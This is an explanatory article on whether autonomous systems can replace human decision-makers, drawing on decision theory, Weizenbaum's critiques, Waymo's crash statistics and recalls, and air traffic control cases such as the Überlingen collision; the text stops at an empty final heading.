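# Whether robots and autonomous systems can fully replace humans in decisions about how society is organised

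## What does it mean for a machine to replace a human decision-maker?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless taxis and the software that banks use to block suspicious card payments. Since the first electronic computers, people have asked whether such systems could also take over decisions about social organisation, which set or apply the rules, burdens and benefits people share. These decisions range from timing a traffic signal to writing the tax code.

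A driverless taxi that brakes for a child in the road makes a different kind of decision from a parliament that sets a rate of income tax. Almost everyone agrees on what the taxi should do, and its engineers learn within seconds whether it did it. An unnecessary stop delays the passengers only briefly, though a failure to stop could kill the child. The decision affects the people in and around the car. Voters disagree about what an income tax is for. Some want to narrow the gap between rich and poor, while others want to let people keep what they have earned. The tax's effects take years to appear, and by then economists struggle to separate them from the effects of other events. Parliament can repeal the tax, but that does not reopen a business that closed because of it. The law also binds everyone in the country, including those who voted against it.

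Many decisions fall between these two. A city can retime a traffic signal overnight and see the result by the next rush hour, but the timing also affects how long drivers and pedestrians each wait, and residents disagree about who should wait longer.

### Degrees of replacement

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. An older and still influential scale, by Sheridan and William Verplank, ranked whole systems on ten levels from manual control to full autonomy, but a single ranking does not show at which stages the person still matters.

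In the taxi, machines carry out all four stages. Sensors detect a shape, software classifies it as a child and selects braking, and the brakes engage. With income tax, computers already do much of the work at three of the stages. They collect earnings records, forecast what a new rate would raise, and calculate and collect what each household owes. The legislature still chooses the rate, so machines have replaced many clerks in taxation but not the legislators.

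A second set of terms, shaped largely by debates about weapons, describes the person's role in the process. Human Rights Watch, in *Losing Humanity* (2012), distinguished robots that can fire only on a human command (human in the loop), robots that fire while supervised by an operator who can override them (on the loop), and robots that fire with no human input (out of the loop). DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, defines the terms more generally as direct involvement in a process, oversight of an otherwise automated process, and absence from it. In a benefits office, a caseworker who signs off each award is in the loop, and a supervisor who watches the awards go out and can halt them is on the loop. If payments start and stop with nobody watching, people are out of the loop.

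These terms can be ambiguous. Human Rights Watch (2013), reviewing the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, pointed out that its category of "autonomous weapon system" included weapons with a human supervisor, so the word "autonomous" alone did not show whether anyone was supervising. The military-ethics guide *Principles into Practice* raises a more basic problem, that many people who use "in the loop" don't define which loop they mean. For example, a tax agency's program might assess every household without human review while legislators rewrite the formula every year. People would then be out of the loop for the assessments but in the loop for the rule. Unless otherwise specified, the three terms are best used for individual decisions, and who sets the rule is best treated as a separate question.

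### Prediction and value judgement

The choosing stage has a standard form in decision theory. Let x be the information to hand, s a possible state of the world and a an action. The decision-maker picks the action a for which this sum is largest:

Σₛ P(s | x) × U(a, s)

For each action, the decision-maker multiplies how likely each possible state is by how good the result would be, adds up these products, and chooses the action with the highest total. P is the prediction, an estimate of what is the case or what will follow from an action. U is the value judgement, a ranking of outcomes as better or worse, including how much each person's gain or loss counts. When engineers write U, or a measurable stand-in for it, into a system as the quantity to raise or lower, it is called the system's objective.

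Suppose a program correctly estimates that a benefit claim has a 20 per cent chance of being fraudulent. The office can pay the claim or stop the money. Two ministers agree that paying a fraudulent claim is a loss of 10 on some common scale, but they disagree about the hardship to an honest claimant whose money is stopped. One counts it as a loss of 5, the other as a loss of 1.

| Action | Claim honest (80%) | Claim fraudulent (20%) | Expected value |
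|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Stop, hardship counted as 5 | −5 | 0 | −4 |
| Stop, hardship counted as 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.8 |

Paying the claim scores −2 for both ministers. The minister who counts hardship as 5 pays it, because stopping it would score −4. The other minister gives hardship less weight and stops the claim, because stopping it scores −0.8. Both use the same facts and forecast, and both do the arithmetic correctly.

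The disagreement can also be hidden in what looks like analysis. If p is the chance of fraud and h the weight on hardship, stopping the money is better whenever p exceeds h ÷ (10 + h). That threshold is about 33 per cent for the first minister and about 9 per cent for the second. Software that reports only "suspicious" or "not suspicious" already applies such a threshold. Whoever chose it made a value judgement, perhaps without noticing, and the caseworker takes the resulting label as fact.

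If the office knew for certain which claims were fraudulent, the ministers would no longer disagree, because both would stop those claims and pay the rest. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) makes the same point about card fraud. A bank that is sure about a transaction knows what to do, and has to work out how bad each kind of error would be only when it is uncertain. But even with a perfect forecast of who would gain and lose from a new income tax rate, members of parliament would still vote on opposite sides, because they rank the known outcomes differently. A good enough machine could therefore settle some political disputes, those that are really about how likely outcomes are (P), but better forecasting would not settle disputes about how to value them (U).

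Agrawal and his co-authors, economists at the University of Toronto, modelled how prediction and judgment interact. In their model, machine learning makes prediction cheap, and "judgment" is the effort of finding out what the payoffs are. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one that may turn out better or worse. For example, the safe action might yield 6, while the risky one yields 10 or 0 with equal chance in each of two equally likely states. Nobody knows in advance which payoff goes with which state.

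Without prediction or judgement, the decision-maker chooses the safe action, which yields 6, because the risky one yields 5 on average. A perfect forecast of the state leaves the result at 6, because the decision-maker still does not know what the risky action would yield in that state. Judgement alone, if it takes no effort, raises the average to 7, because the decision-maker can choose the risky action when it beats the safe one in both states. Prediction and judgement together yield 8 on average. Prediction therefore adds 1, but only when combined with judgement, and it raises the value of judgement from 1 to 2.

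The economic case for expecting cheaper prediction to raise the value of human judgement holds only under certain conditions. Agrawal and colleagues find that the two are complements as long as judgement is fairly slow or difficult, because a forecast then saves the effort of thinking through cases that will never arise. If judgement is already so quick that the decision-maker would think through every case anyway, improving judgement further reduces the value of a forecast. An earlier paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), shows that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them.

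Two assumptions limit what the model can say about government. The first is that only humans can judge. The economists assumed this because no AI at the time could infer a person's payoffs beyond rudimentary experiments in closed settings, so the assumption reflects the technology of the late 2010s and proves nothing about machines in general. The second, which matters more for politics, is that there is a single decision-maker with one set of payoffs to discover. A bank can think harder and work out what it loses by wrongly refusing a customer, but members of a parliament who think harder may only learn how much they disagree.

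Engineers and regulators made the driverless taxi's value judgements beforehand, when they decided how the car should trade a passenger's time against a small risk to a pedestrian. The car now applies those judgements many times a day. It could fully replace the driver at the moment of action because people could write down the objective in advance, well enough for the purpose.

### The governing machine

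The idea of handing political decisions to a machine is almost as old as the computer. On 28 December 1948, the newspaper Le Monde published an article by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar trained in mathematical logic, on Norbert Wiener's new book *Cybernetics*. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine, that would collect data on production, markets and opinion, forecast developments, and find the most favourable decision. The article, which Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints in full, treats government as a game in John von Neumann's mathematical sense. In his account, a state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every game, and could offer everyone else a choice between ruin and cooperation with its plan without using violence.

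Dubarle thought the machine was some way off, mainly because human affairs are hard to predict when the rules of the game change as the players react to the results. He cited the Gallup poll's failure in that year's American presidential election. He argued that forecasts would hold steady only if most of the players were too ignorant to react, or had enough goodwill to leave the decisions to a few. He found both of these political solutions to the technical problem alarming.

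Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), quoted the article at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, later revised), but his own fear was that some group of people would use the machine to increase their control over the rest. He thought the machine was far too crude to seize control itself. That remark is now outdated, but his fear did not depend on it, because a more capable machine would serve such a group better.

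Wiener also made a distinction close to the one between P and U. Americans, he wrote, had plenty of "know-how" but too little "know-what", the ability to determine what their purposes should be. He warned that a decision machine that cannot learn will follow its instructions completely literally, like the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, which grants a father's wish for money in the form of compensation for his son's death. A machine that can learn will not necessarily decide as its owners would have. He regarded government bureaus, armies and corporations that use people as cogs as machines of flesh and blood with the same defect. This matters when comparing human and machine rule, because the human alternative is often a large office following its own procedures rather than a wise individual.

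### Able, better, entitled

"A machine can replace a legislator" may mean that the machine can make the kinds of decisions a legislator makes, that its decisions would be better, or that it would have the right to make them. People easily confuse these meanings, but evidence for one is not evidence for another.

A machine's ability to produce a decision is the easiest thing to establish, since even a very simple program can output a tax rate. Whether that rate is better than parliament's depends on how outcomes are ranked. People mostly agree on how to judge taxis, and researchers can count crashes. There is less agreement about taxes, so a claim that a machine sets them better has to specify whose ranking of outcomes it uses. The right to decide, which political theorists call legitimacy, is separate from the quality of the decisions. An economist who writes an excellent budget does not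 thereby gain the finance minister's right to issue it.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, based much of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) on the difference between what computers can do and what people ought to let them do. In a passage quoted in Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023), he wrote that computers can make judicial decisions but should not be given the task. Even when a computer's verdict happened to be right, he argued, it would always rest on "bases no human being should be willing to accept". In the fuller extract in Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024), Weizenbaum adds that because we do not yet know how to make computers wise, we should not now give them tasks that demand wisdom.

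The argument from wisdom contains the word "now" and would lapse if someone built a wise machine, but the argument from unacceptable bases would not. Weizenbaum rested the second argument partly on the claim that a computer's knowledge comes from a different kind of experience of the world, so its intelligence must stay alien to a certain range of human affairs however powerful it becomes. He explicitly set no upper limit on that power. When the AI pioneer John McCarthy reviewed the book, he asked what could be wrong with computer psychotherapy if it cured people. *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976) answers that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that the harm a treatment does also matters. Weizenbaum believed that treatment by machine would teach patients to regard themselves as objects. He allowed that one may disagree, and he offered no evidence beyond an analogy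 with surgeons who come to see everyone as something to cut and sew.

His most durable objection dates from 1972. In another passage that Berry quotes, he wrote that when a computer makes a decision, no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", so there is no basis on which to challenge it. The objection is partly about accountability, which means that an identifiable person or body must answer for a decision and can be sanctioned or removed. It is also about contestability, which means that those affected can in practice get a decision changed. Using a machine does not by itself cause either loss. A legislature that adopts a tax program by statute can still answer for it at the next election, and a court can still hear a taxpayer's appeal against their bill. But somebody has to set up and maintain those arrangements, and an official who can blame the computer has less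 reason to do so.

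## Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

Driving is the best-documented case of machines fully replacing human decision-makers. In parts of several American cities, passengers can order a taxi with no human driver. The largest operator, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, must report its crashes to the federal government and chooses to publish its mileage, so researchers can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same places.

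The standards body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, explains the upper levels in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). A Level 2 car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver stays on the loop and has to watch the road throughout, which people do poorly. At Level 3 the driver can stop watching but must take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 car, such as a Waymo robotaxi, has no driver in the loop and drives itself under certain conditions, for example on particular streets or in particular weather. Level 5 cars, which could drive anywhere, do not yet exist.

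### The 94 per cent claim

Supporters of driverless cars often argue that human error causes 94 per cent of crashes, so removing the driver would prevent almost all of them. The figure comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency. Between 2005 and 2007 its investigators studied 5,470 crashes, a sample representing about 2.2 million nationwide. For each crash they identified a "critical reason", the last event in the chain that led to it. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015) assigns that reason to the driver in 94 per cent of cases.

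The agency warned that the critical reason "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" or as an assignment of fault (quoted in Streetsblog USA, 2020). Suppose someone drives too fast along an unlit road and hits a man who is crossing there because the nearest crossing is a mile away. An investigator would probably record the driver's speed as the critical reason, but a street light or a closer crossing might also have saved the man. Other surveys that produced similar numbers measured different things. Stanford CIS (2013) lists a 1980 British study that found driver error, pedestrian error or impairment to be the main factor in 95 per cent of crashes, and a 2001 American study that reached 99 per cent by counting any driver error that "caused or contributed to" the crash.

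Even if drivers did cause 94 per cent of crashes, replacing some of them with software would not prevent that share, because the software makes mistakes of its own and human drivers can still run into a driverless car. Researchers have to estimate the net effect from measured crash rates.

### Waymo's crash record

Crash rates are hard to compare because companies and private drivers report crashes differently. Until 2025, NHTSA required companies to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police. To account for this difference, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' reports for their IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, and kept only the crashes that a person would normally have reported.

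The researchers started with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which came to 977 incidents after they removed duplicates. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, were not really crashes or occurred with the automation switched off, along with two that lacked a usable description. For each of the remaining 736 crashes, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" for 80 and "maybe" for 79, and cautiously counted both, giving 159 crashes, or 22 per cent. Of these, 89 involved Waymo cars, 64 of which had no human driver.

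The human figures came from police records and traffic estimates for the same urban areas. The researchers left out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet run. The calculation is then simple:

- Waymo: 64 crashes ÷ 49.96 million miles = 1.28 per million miles
- Human drivers: 901,525 crashes ÷ 221,992 million miles = 4.06 per million miles
- Reduction: 1 − (1.28 ÷ 4.06) = 0.68, or 68 per cent

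The study includes only 64 Waymo crashes, so chance could have affected its estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction is 60 to 75 per cent.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
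| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |

The Austin result is based on two crashes. With one fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been 48 per cent below the human rate instead of 4 per cent above it. In San Francisco, the comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage, because the human figure covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mainly in the dense city, where crashes are more common. The mix of cities makes little difference to the overall result. At the human rate in each city, Waymo would have had about 192 crashes over the same mileage, three times the actual number.

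Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, at 0.28 per million miles against 1.49. That count leaves out seven Waymo crashes with no record of injury severity. If all seven had hurt someone, the reduction would still be about 72 per cent. Waymo's cars also ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes, so most of the remaining crashes would be hard to prevent by improving Waymo's driving alone.

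Waymo's own analysis covers far more driving, 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo estimates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. It estimates that human drivers would have had 93 crashes that injured pedestrians and 65 that injured cyclists, while its cars had 7 and 9. The IIHS data showed a slightly higher rate of cyclist crashes for Waymo than for human drivers, but that was based on only three crashes.

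Waymo's choice of human benchmark greatly affects these numbers. The company raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes, and weights it towards the districts where its cars drive most. In San Francisco, the resulting rate is 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.27 in the IIHS study. Waymo also counts more of its own minor injuries than the IIHS researchers did, so its figures are higher for both human drivers and its own cars, and the overall reductions are almost the same, at 82 and 81 per cent. This agreement makes the result more credible, although both analyses depend on crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied.

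### Who and what the comparison leaves out

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. It is the right benchmark for a city that wants to know what would happen if robotaxis replaced some of its traffic. A sober, rested driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi needs a comparison with other sober, rested drivers, but nobody has the mileage data to make it. Waymo cites a partial substitute, a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars led to 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in recent models. Newer vehicles therefore do not explain the gap, but drink and tiredness might explain some of it.

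Deaths are too rare to compare with confidence. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have had about one in the distance Waymo covered, so Waymo's record of none is weak evidence. Even 271 million miles would produce only about six fatal crashes. Waymo does not report deaths separately, saying it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

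Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes involved an empty car, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag went off, a measure that does not depend on whether anyone was in its car, have also fallen by 82 per cent. Empty cars also add traffic, and Teoh and colleagues warn that enough extra driving could cancel out the safety benefit. For that to happen at Waymo's present injury rate, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

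The conditions were also favourable. Waymo chose the streets its cars drove on, its cities get little or no snow, and its published comparison still excludes freeways. The IIHS data end in 2024, before most of Waymo's expansion. Waymo (2026) put its total at 220 million miles in March, and its fleet now drives about as far every three months as it did in the entire IIHS study.

These results apply only to Waymo. Its rival Cruise had 41 driverless crashes serious enough for the IIHS count, but did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road in 2023 after one dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Other operators still do not disclose enough mileage data for anyone to know whether their cars are safer than human drivers.

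### Unfamiliar failures

Robotaxis also fail in ways that ordinary drivers seldom do. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' movements, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while children might be crossing. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions, so crash statistics could not have revealed the fault.

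All 3,067 cars in Waymo's recall ran the same faulty software. A human driver who misunderstands a rule endangers the people nearby, but a bad update can put the same error in a whole fleet. A correction can spread just as quickly. Waymo updated every affected car within two weeks in November 2025, but the update may not have solved the problem. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reported a new investigation into the recall a year later. According to The Machine Record, NHTSA found that most of the incidents reported to it had happened after the update was complete.

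A second recall concerned freeways, where Waymo had begun to drive without a human at the wheel. On two days in April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these incidents to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another recall that year, of cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road.

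The most disruptive failure came on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to about a third of San Francisco and the traffic lights went out. Waymo's cars treat a signal that is out as a four-way stop, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. So many requests arrived at once that they backed up, and cars stood waiting in the road.

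During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's robotaxis stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times, according to company data cited by city officials. The officials also said that people had to move over 60 cars by hand (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The Voice reported that just over 800 robotaxis had entered the area, so some must have stalled more than once. In at least one case, emergency staff trying to reach Waymo waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. In a filing to the state regulator, San Francisco identified three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response.

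Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The distinction matters to engineers, but a stationary robotaxi delays a fire crew by the same amount in either case, and crash rates do not include that delay. Human drivers may handle a dark junction badly, but they do not all depend on the same small staff for permission to continue.

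### What people still do

Waymo's driverless cars still rely on people. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote-assistance workers are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. When the software cannot resolve a situation with enough confidence, it sends them a question, and it can reject their answer. The workers do not monitor the cars continuously or steer them. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the company told a US senator some staff can also prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour, but had done this only in training.

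One worker could not drive 43 cars, so the software must make nearly all of the driving decisions. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked seven companies how often their software needs help, and all seven refused to answer. The report also describes a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. The software can reject bad advice, but that did not prevent the mistake.

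Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the robotaxi and its remote assistant need to be safe together. The crash rates already measure that combination, so remote help does not invalidate them. But because of that help, nobody outside the companies can tell how the cars would perform on their own.

People also decide where and when the cars may run. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix for the flooding problem. One company committee restricted freeway driving after the construction-zone incidents, and another decided on the recall. Cities have less influence. After robotaxis contributed to a traffic breakdown on 4 July 2026, San Francisco's mayor wrote a letter about the problem, but KQED notes that local governments lack control over how companies deploy the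 cars. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that city officials and Waymo agree that emergency crews do too much of the work of removing stranded vehicles. The cars' software does not make the value judgement of whether fewer crashes are worth an occasional blocked fire engine.

### Who is responsible when nobody drives

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can legally drive itself in Great Britain only after the government has authorised it and a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, has accepted responsibility for how it drives. If the car breaks traffic rules, regulators can fine the company, order it to put matters right, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. This answers Weizenbaum's objection that nobody is responsible for what a computer decides, which seems to apply to driverless cars because traffic law traditionally punishes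 the driver.

Some self-driving cars will still carry a person able to take the wheel, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. That person does not commit an offence if the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance, and become the driver again if the car issues a request to take over and the time allowed for the handover runs out. A robotaxi has no such person, so a licensed operator takes on duties such as dealing with breakdowns. Managers can face criminal charges if their company withholds safety information from regulators or gives them false safety information.

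A separate, earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. When a self-driving car causes a crash, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. An injured cyclist, for example, does not have to prove which software fault caused the crash.

The 2024 Act also sets a stricter standard than the crash studies do. Its safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a group that excludes the drunk and distracted drivers who raise the average human crash rate. Waymo's 68 per cent reduction would not by itself show that a car meets this standard. The government plans to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so the courts have yet to test it.

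### Why replacement was possible

Almost everyone wants fewer crashes, and crashes can be counted. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, so its engineers regularly find errors to learn from, and they can compare the cars' record with hundreds of thousands of crashes by human drivers. The company was able to start on a few streets in good weather and add harder conditions later. When its cars had problems on freeways in May 2026, it was able to restrict freeway service for five weeks while human drivers kept using those roads. A car that cannot interpret a scene can usually stop safely, but the San Francisco power cut showed that this works less well when hundreds of cars stop at once.

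Traffic law also settles many conflicts between goals in advance. Waymo's software prioritised keeping out of a bus's way over waiting for the children getting off it. Engineers could identify this as a fault because the law already required cars to wait.

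## Why does air traffic control still depend on people?

Air traffic control has much in common with driving. Almost everyone agrees that the goal is to keep aircraft apart and moving, and regulators record the failures. Engineers have been automating parts of the work since the 1960s, but human controllers still direct airline traffic. This is largely because an aircraft in flight cannot stop the way a robotaxi usually does when its software is unsure.

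### What controllers do

*Why a problem on the ground can affect flights* (Bohrer and D'Innocenzio, 2026) describes the three layers of control that an airline flight passes through in the United States. Tower controllers direct take-offs and landings, approach controllers guide aircraft near the airport, and 22 regional centres managed by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handle the long stretch in between. At each boundary, a controller makes sure the aircraft is on a colleague's screen before the pilot starts talking to that colleague.

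Controllers at the regional centres normally keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Nearer the airport, they merge arrivals into a queue for the runway, leaving longer gaps behind heavy jets because their wake can roll a smaller aircraft. Computers are good at this kind of calculation, but other parts of the job are closer to negotiation. A pilot may ask for a different altitude to escape turbulence, or refuse a heading that leads into a storm, and the controller has to find a response that also works for the other aircraft.

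Routine procedures are least adequate in emergencies. On 15 January 2009, geese disabled both engines of a US Airways jet that had just left New York's LaGuardia Airport. The airline's checklist for losing both engines was designed for a jet at cruising height, but this one was below 3,000 feet. Within about three minutes, the controller, Patrick Harten, had asked the tower to stop departures and offered the crew runways at two airports. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, judged that he could reach neither and landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived.

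Software already gathers and analyses most of the information. It combines radar returns with flight plans, projects each aircraft's path, warns of conflicts and suggests an order of arrival. A person still chooses the instruction and gives it to the pilot.

In the early 1980s the FAA planned to automate that step too, in a project called Automated En Route Air Traffic Control. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, advised against it in *Scenarios for Evolution of Air Traffic Control* (Wesson and colleagues, 1981). They argued that controllers shut out of routine decisions could not safely take over when the computer failed, and proposed that people and software share the work. The FAA never put the fully automated version into service.

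### When pilots must obey the machine

In one situation, pilots must follow a machine even if a controller tells them otherwise. Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system, or TCAS, which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second. From the replies it estimates the time left before they meet:

time left = distance ÷ closing speed

Two jets flying towards each other at 450 knots have a closing speed of 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per second, so they have 35 seconds left when they are 8.75 nautical miles apart. At cruising altitude, if their heights also conflict, this is roughly when the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issues a "resolution advisory", a spoken instruction such as "climb, climb". The units on the two aircraft coordinate by radio so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The controller usually learns of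 the advisory only when a pilot reports it.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a DHL cargo Boeing and a Russian Tupolev airliner carrying mostly schoolchildren were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone line and the conflict warning on his screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not get through to him.

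The controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who did not know about the TCAS instructions and repeated his own. Both aircraft descended and collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

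The controller had given the Boeing no instruction, so following him would have meant staying level. The crews' choices could have combined in four ways:

| Tupolev's crew follows | Boeing's crew follows | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Controller (descend) | Controller (stay level) | Tupolev passes about 1,100 feet below |
| TCAS (climb) | TCAS (descend) | Tupolev passes above |
| TCAS (climb) | Controller (stay level) | Tupolev passes above |
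| Controller (descend) | TCAS (descend) | Collision |

The controller's instruction was late, but it would probably have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. The danger came from having two authorities, the controller and TCAS, and no clear rule about which one to follow. Two Japan Airlines jets had narrowly missed each other in the same way 17 months earlier. German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

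In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, changed its rules so that pilots must follow a resolution advisory, an instruction from the aircraft's collision-avoidance system, even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to alter the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. There were good reasons to prefer the automated system, which updates every second, reaches both crews at once, and still works when the controller has missed the conflict.

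Pilots usually fly the manoeuvre themselves, but since 2009 some Airbus autopilots have been able to do it. A newer system, ACAS X, chooses its advice by combining the probabilities of different flight paths with a large penalty for a collision and a small one for a needless alert. This is the decision theory calculation using probabilities (P) and utilities (U). Choosing the utilities causes little difficulty here because nobody disputes that a collision is far worse than an unnecessary climb.

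TCAS has a narrow role. It does not issue resolution advisories close to the ground, where an order to descend could be fatal. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional jet collided at about 300 feet near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The controller had approved the helicopter crew's request to keep clear of the jet by sight. Human control can also fail badly, so the case for keeping controllers cannot rest on their always being safer than software.

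### Trains that can stop

Metro lines are much more automated than air traffic control. Lille, in northern France, opened a line in 1983 whose trains run with no staff on board, and Paris later automated busy lines that had used drivers for decades. The International Association of Public Transport counted 64 fully automated lines in 42 cities in 2018.

These trains encounter far fewer situations than aircraft or robotaxis do. Tunnels, fences and often platform doors keep people off the track, and the trains can move only forwards or backwards. If the software cannot locate a train, it can apply the brakes. Staff in a control room supervise the line and send help, so they are on the loop, but the trains can stop safely without them.

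A train that catches fire in a tunnel should usually continue to the next station, where passengers can get out, instead of stopping. Such exceptions are few enough for operators to decide on a response beforehand. Closed tracks do not prevent every accident. In June 2019 a driverless train in Yokohama set off in the wrong direction and hit a buffer, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the train's motors.

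An airliner that loses contact with the ground has to land before its fuel runs out. Where it should land depends on the weather, the runway and the other aircraft that need to land. Pilots have standard procedures for losing radio contact, but when hundreds of flights are affected at once, someone has to adapt the plan as the situation changes.

### The American programme in 2026

The United States is adding AI to air traffic management, but so far only to give advice. In June 2026 the FAA awarded a contract to Air Space Intelligence, a software company. On 21 September it launched the resulting $875 million system at three airports serving Washington, according to NPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). The system, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), analyses schedules, weather and airport capacity to predict congestion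 and conflicts, and gives airlines and controllers a shared set of data, as TechSpot's *Air traffic control assisted by AI could arrive* explains.

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the technology would be "AI that will provide information" to controllers, and called its adoption "a slow roll into the airspace". Ryan (2026), in *Duffy: AI Will Assist, Not Replace, Air Traffic Controllers*, reports that these are specialised tools rather than the most advanced general-purpose models. Duffy expects them to reduce delays and controllers' stress.

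Critics told NPR that SMART would not solve the larger problems of air traffic control. Staffing is one of them. EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 13,164 controllers in 2025, about 6 per cent fewer than in 2015, while flights had risen by about 10 per cent. That is roughly 17 per cent more flights per controller. TechSpot puts the current workforce at about 11,000, perhaps because its figure leaves out trainees. The GAO also found that the FAA had no full cost estimate for its wider modernisation programme and no master schedule combining the projects in its first phase. Better predictions could make controllers' work easier, but the FAA would still have to train new controllers and replace old wiring.

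### The November 2026 grounding

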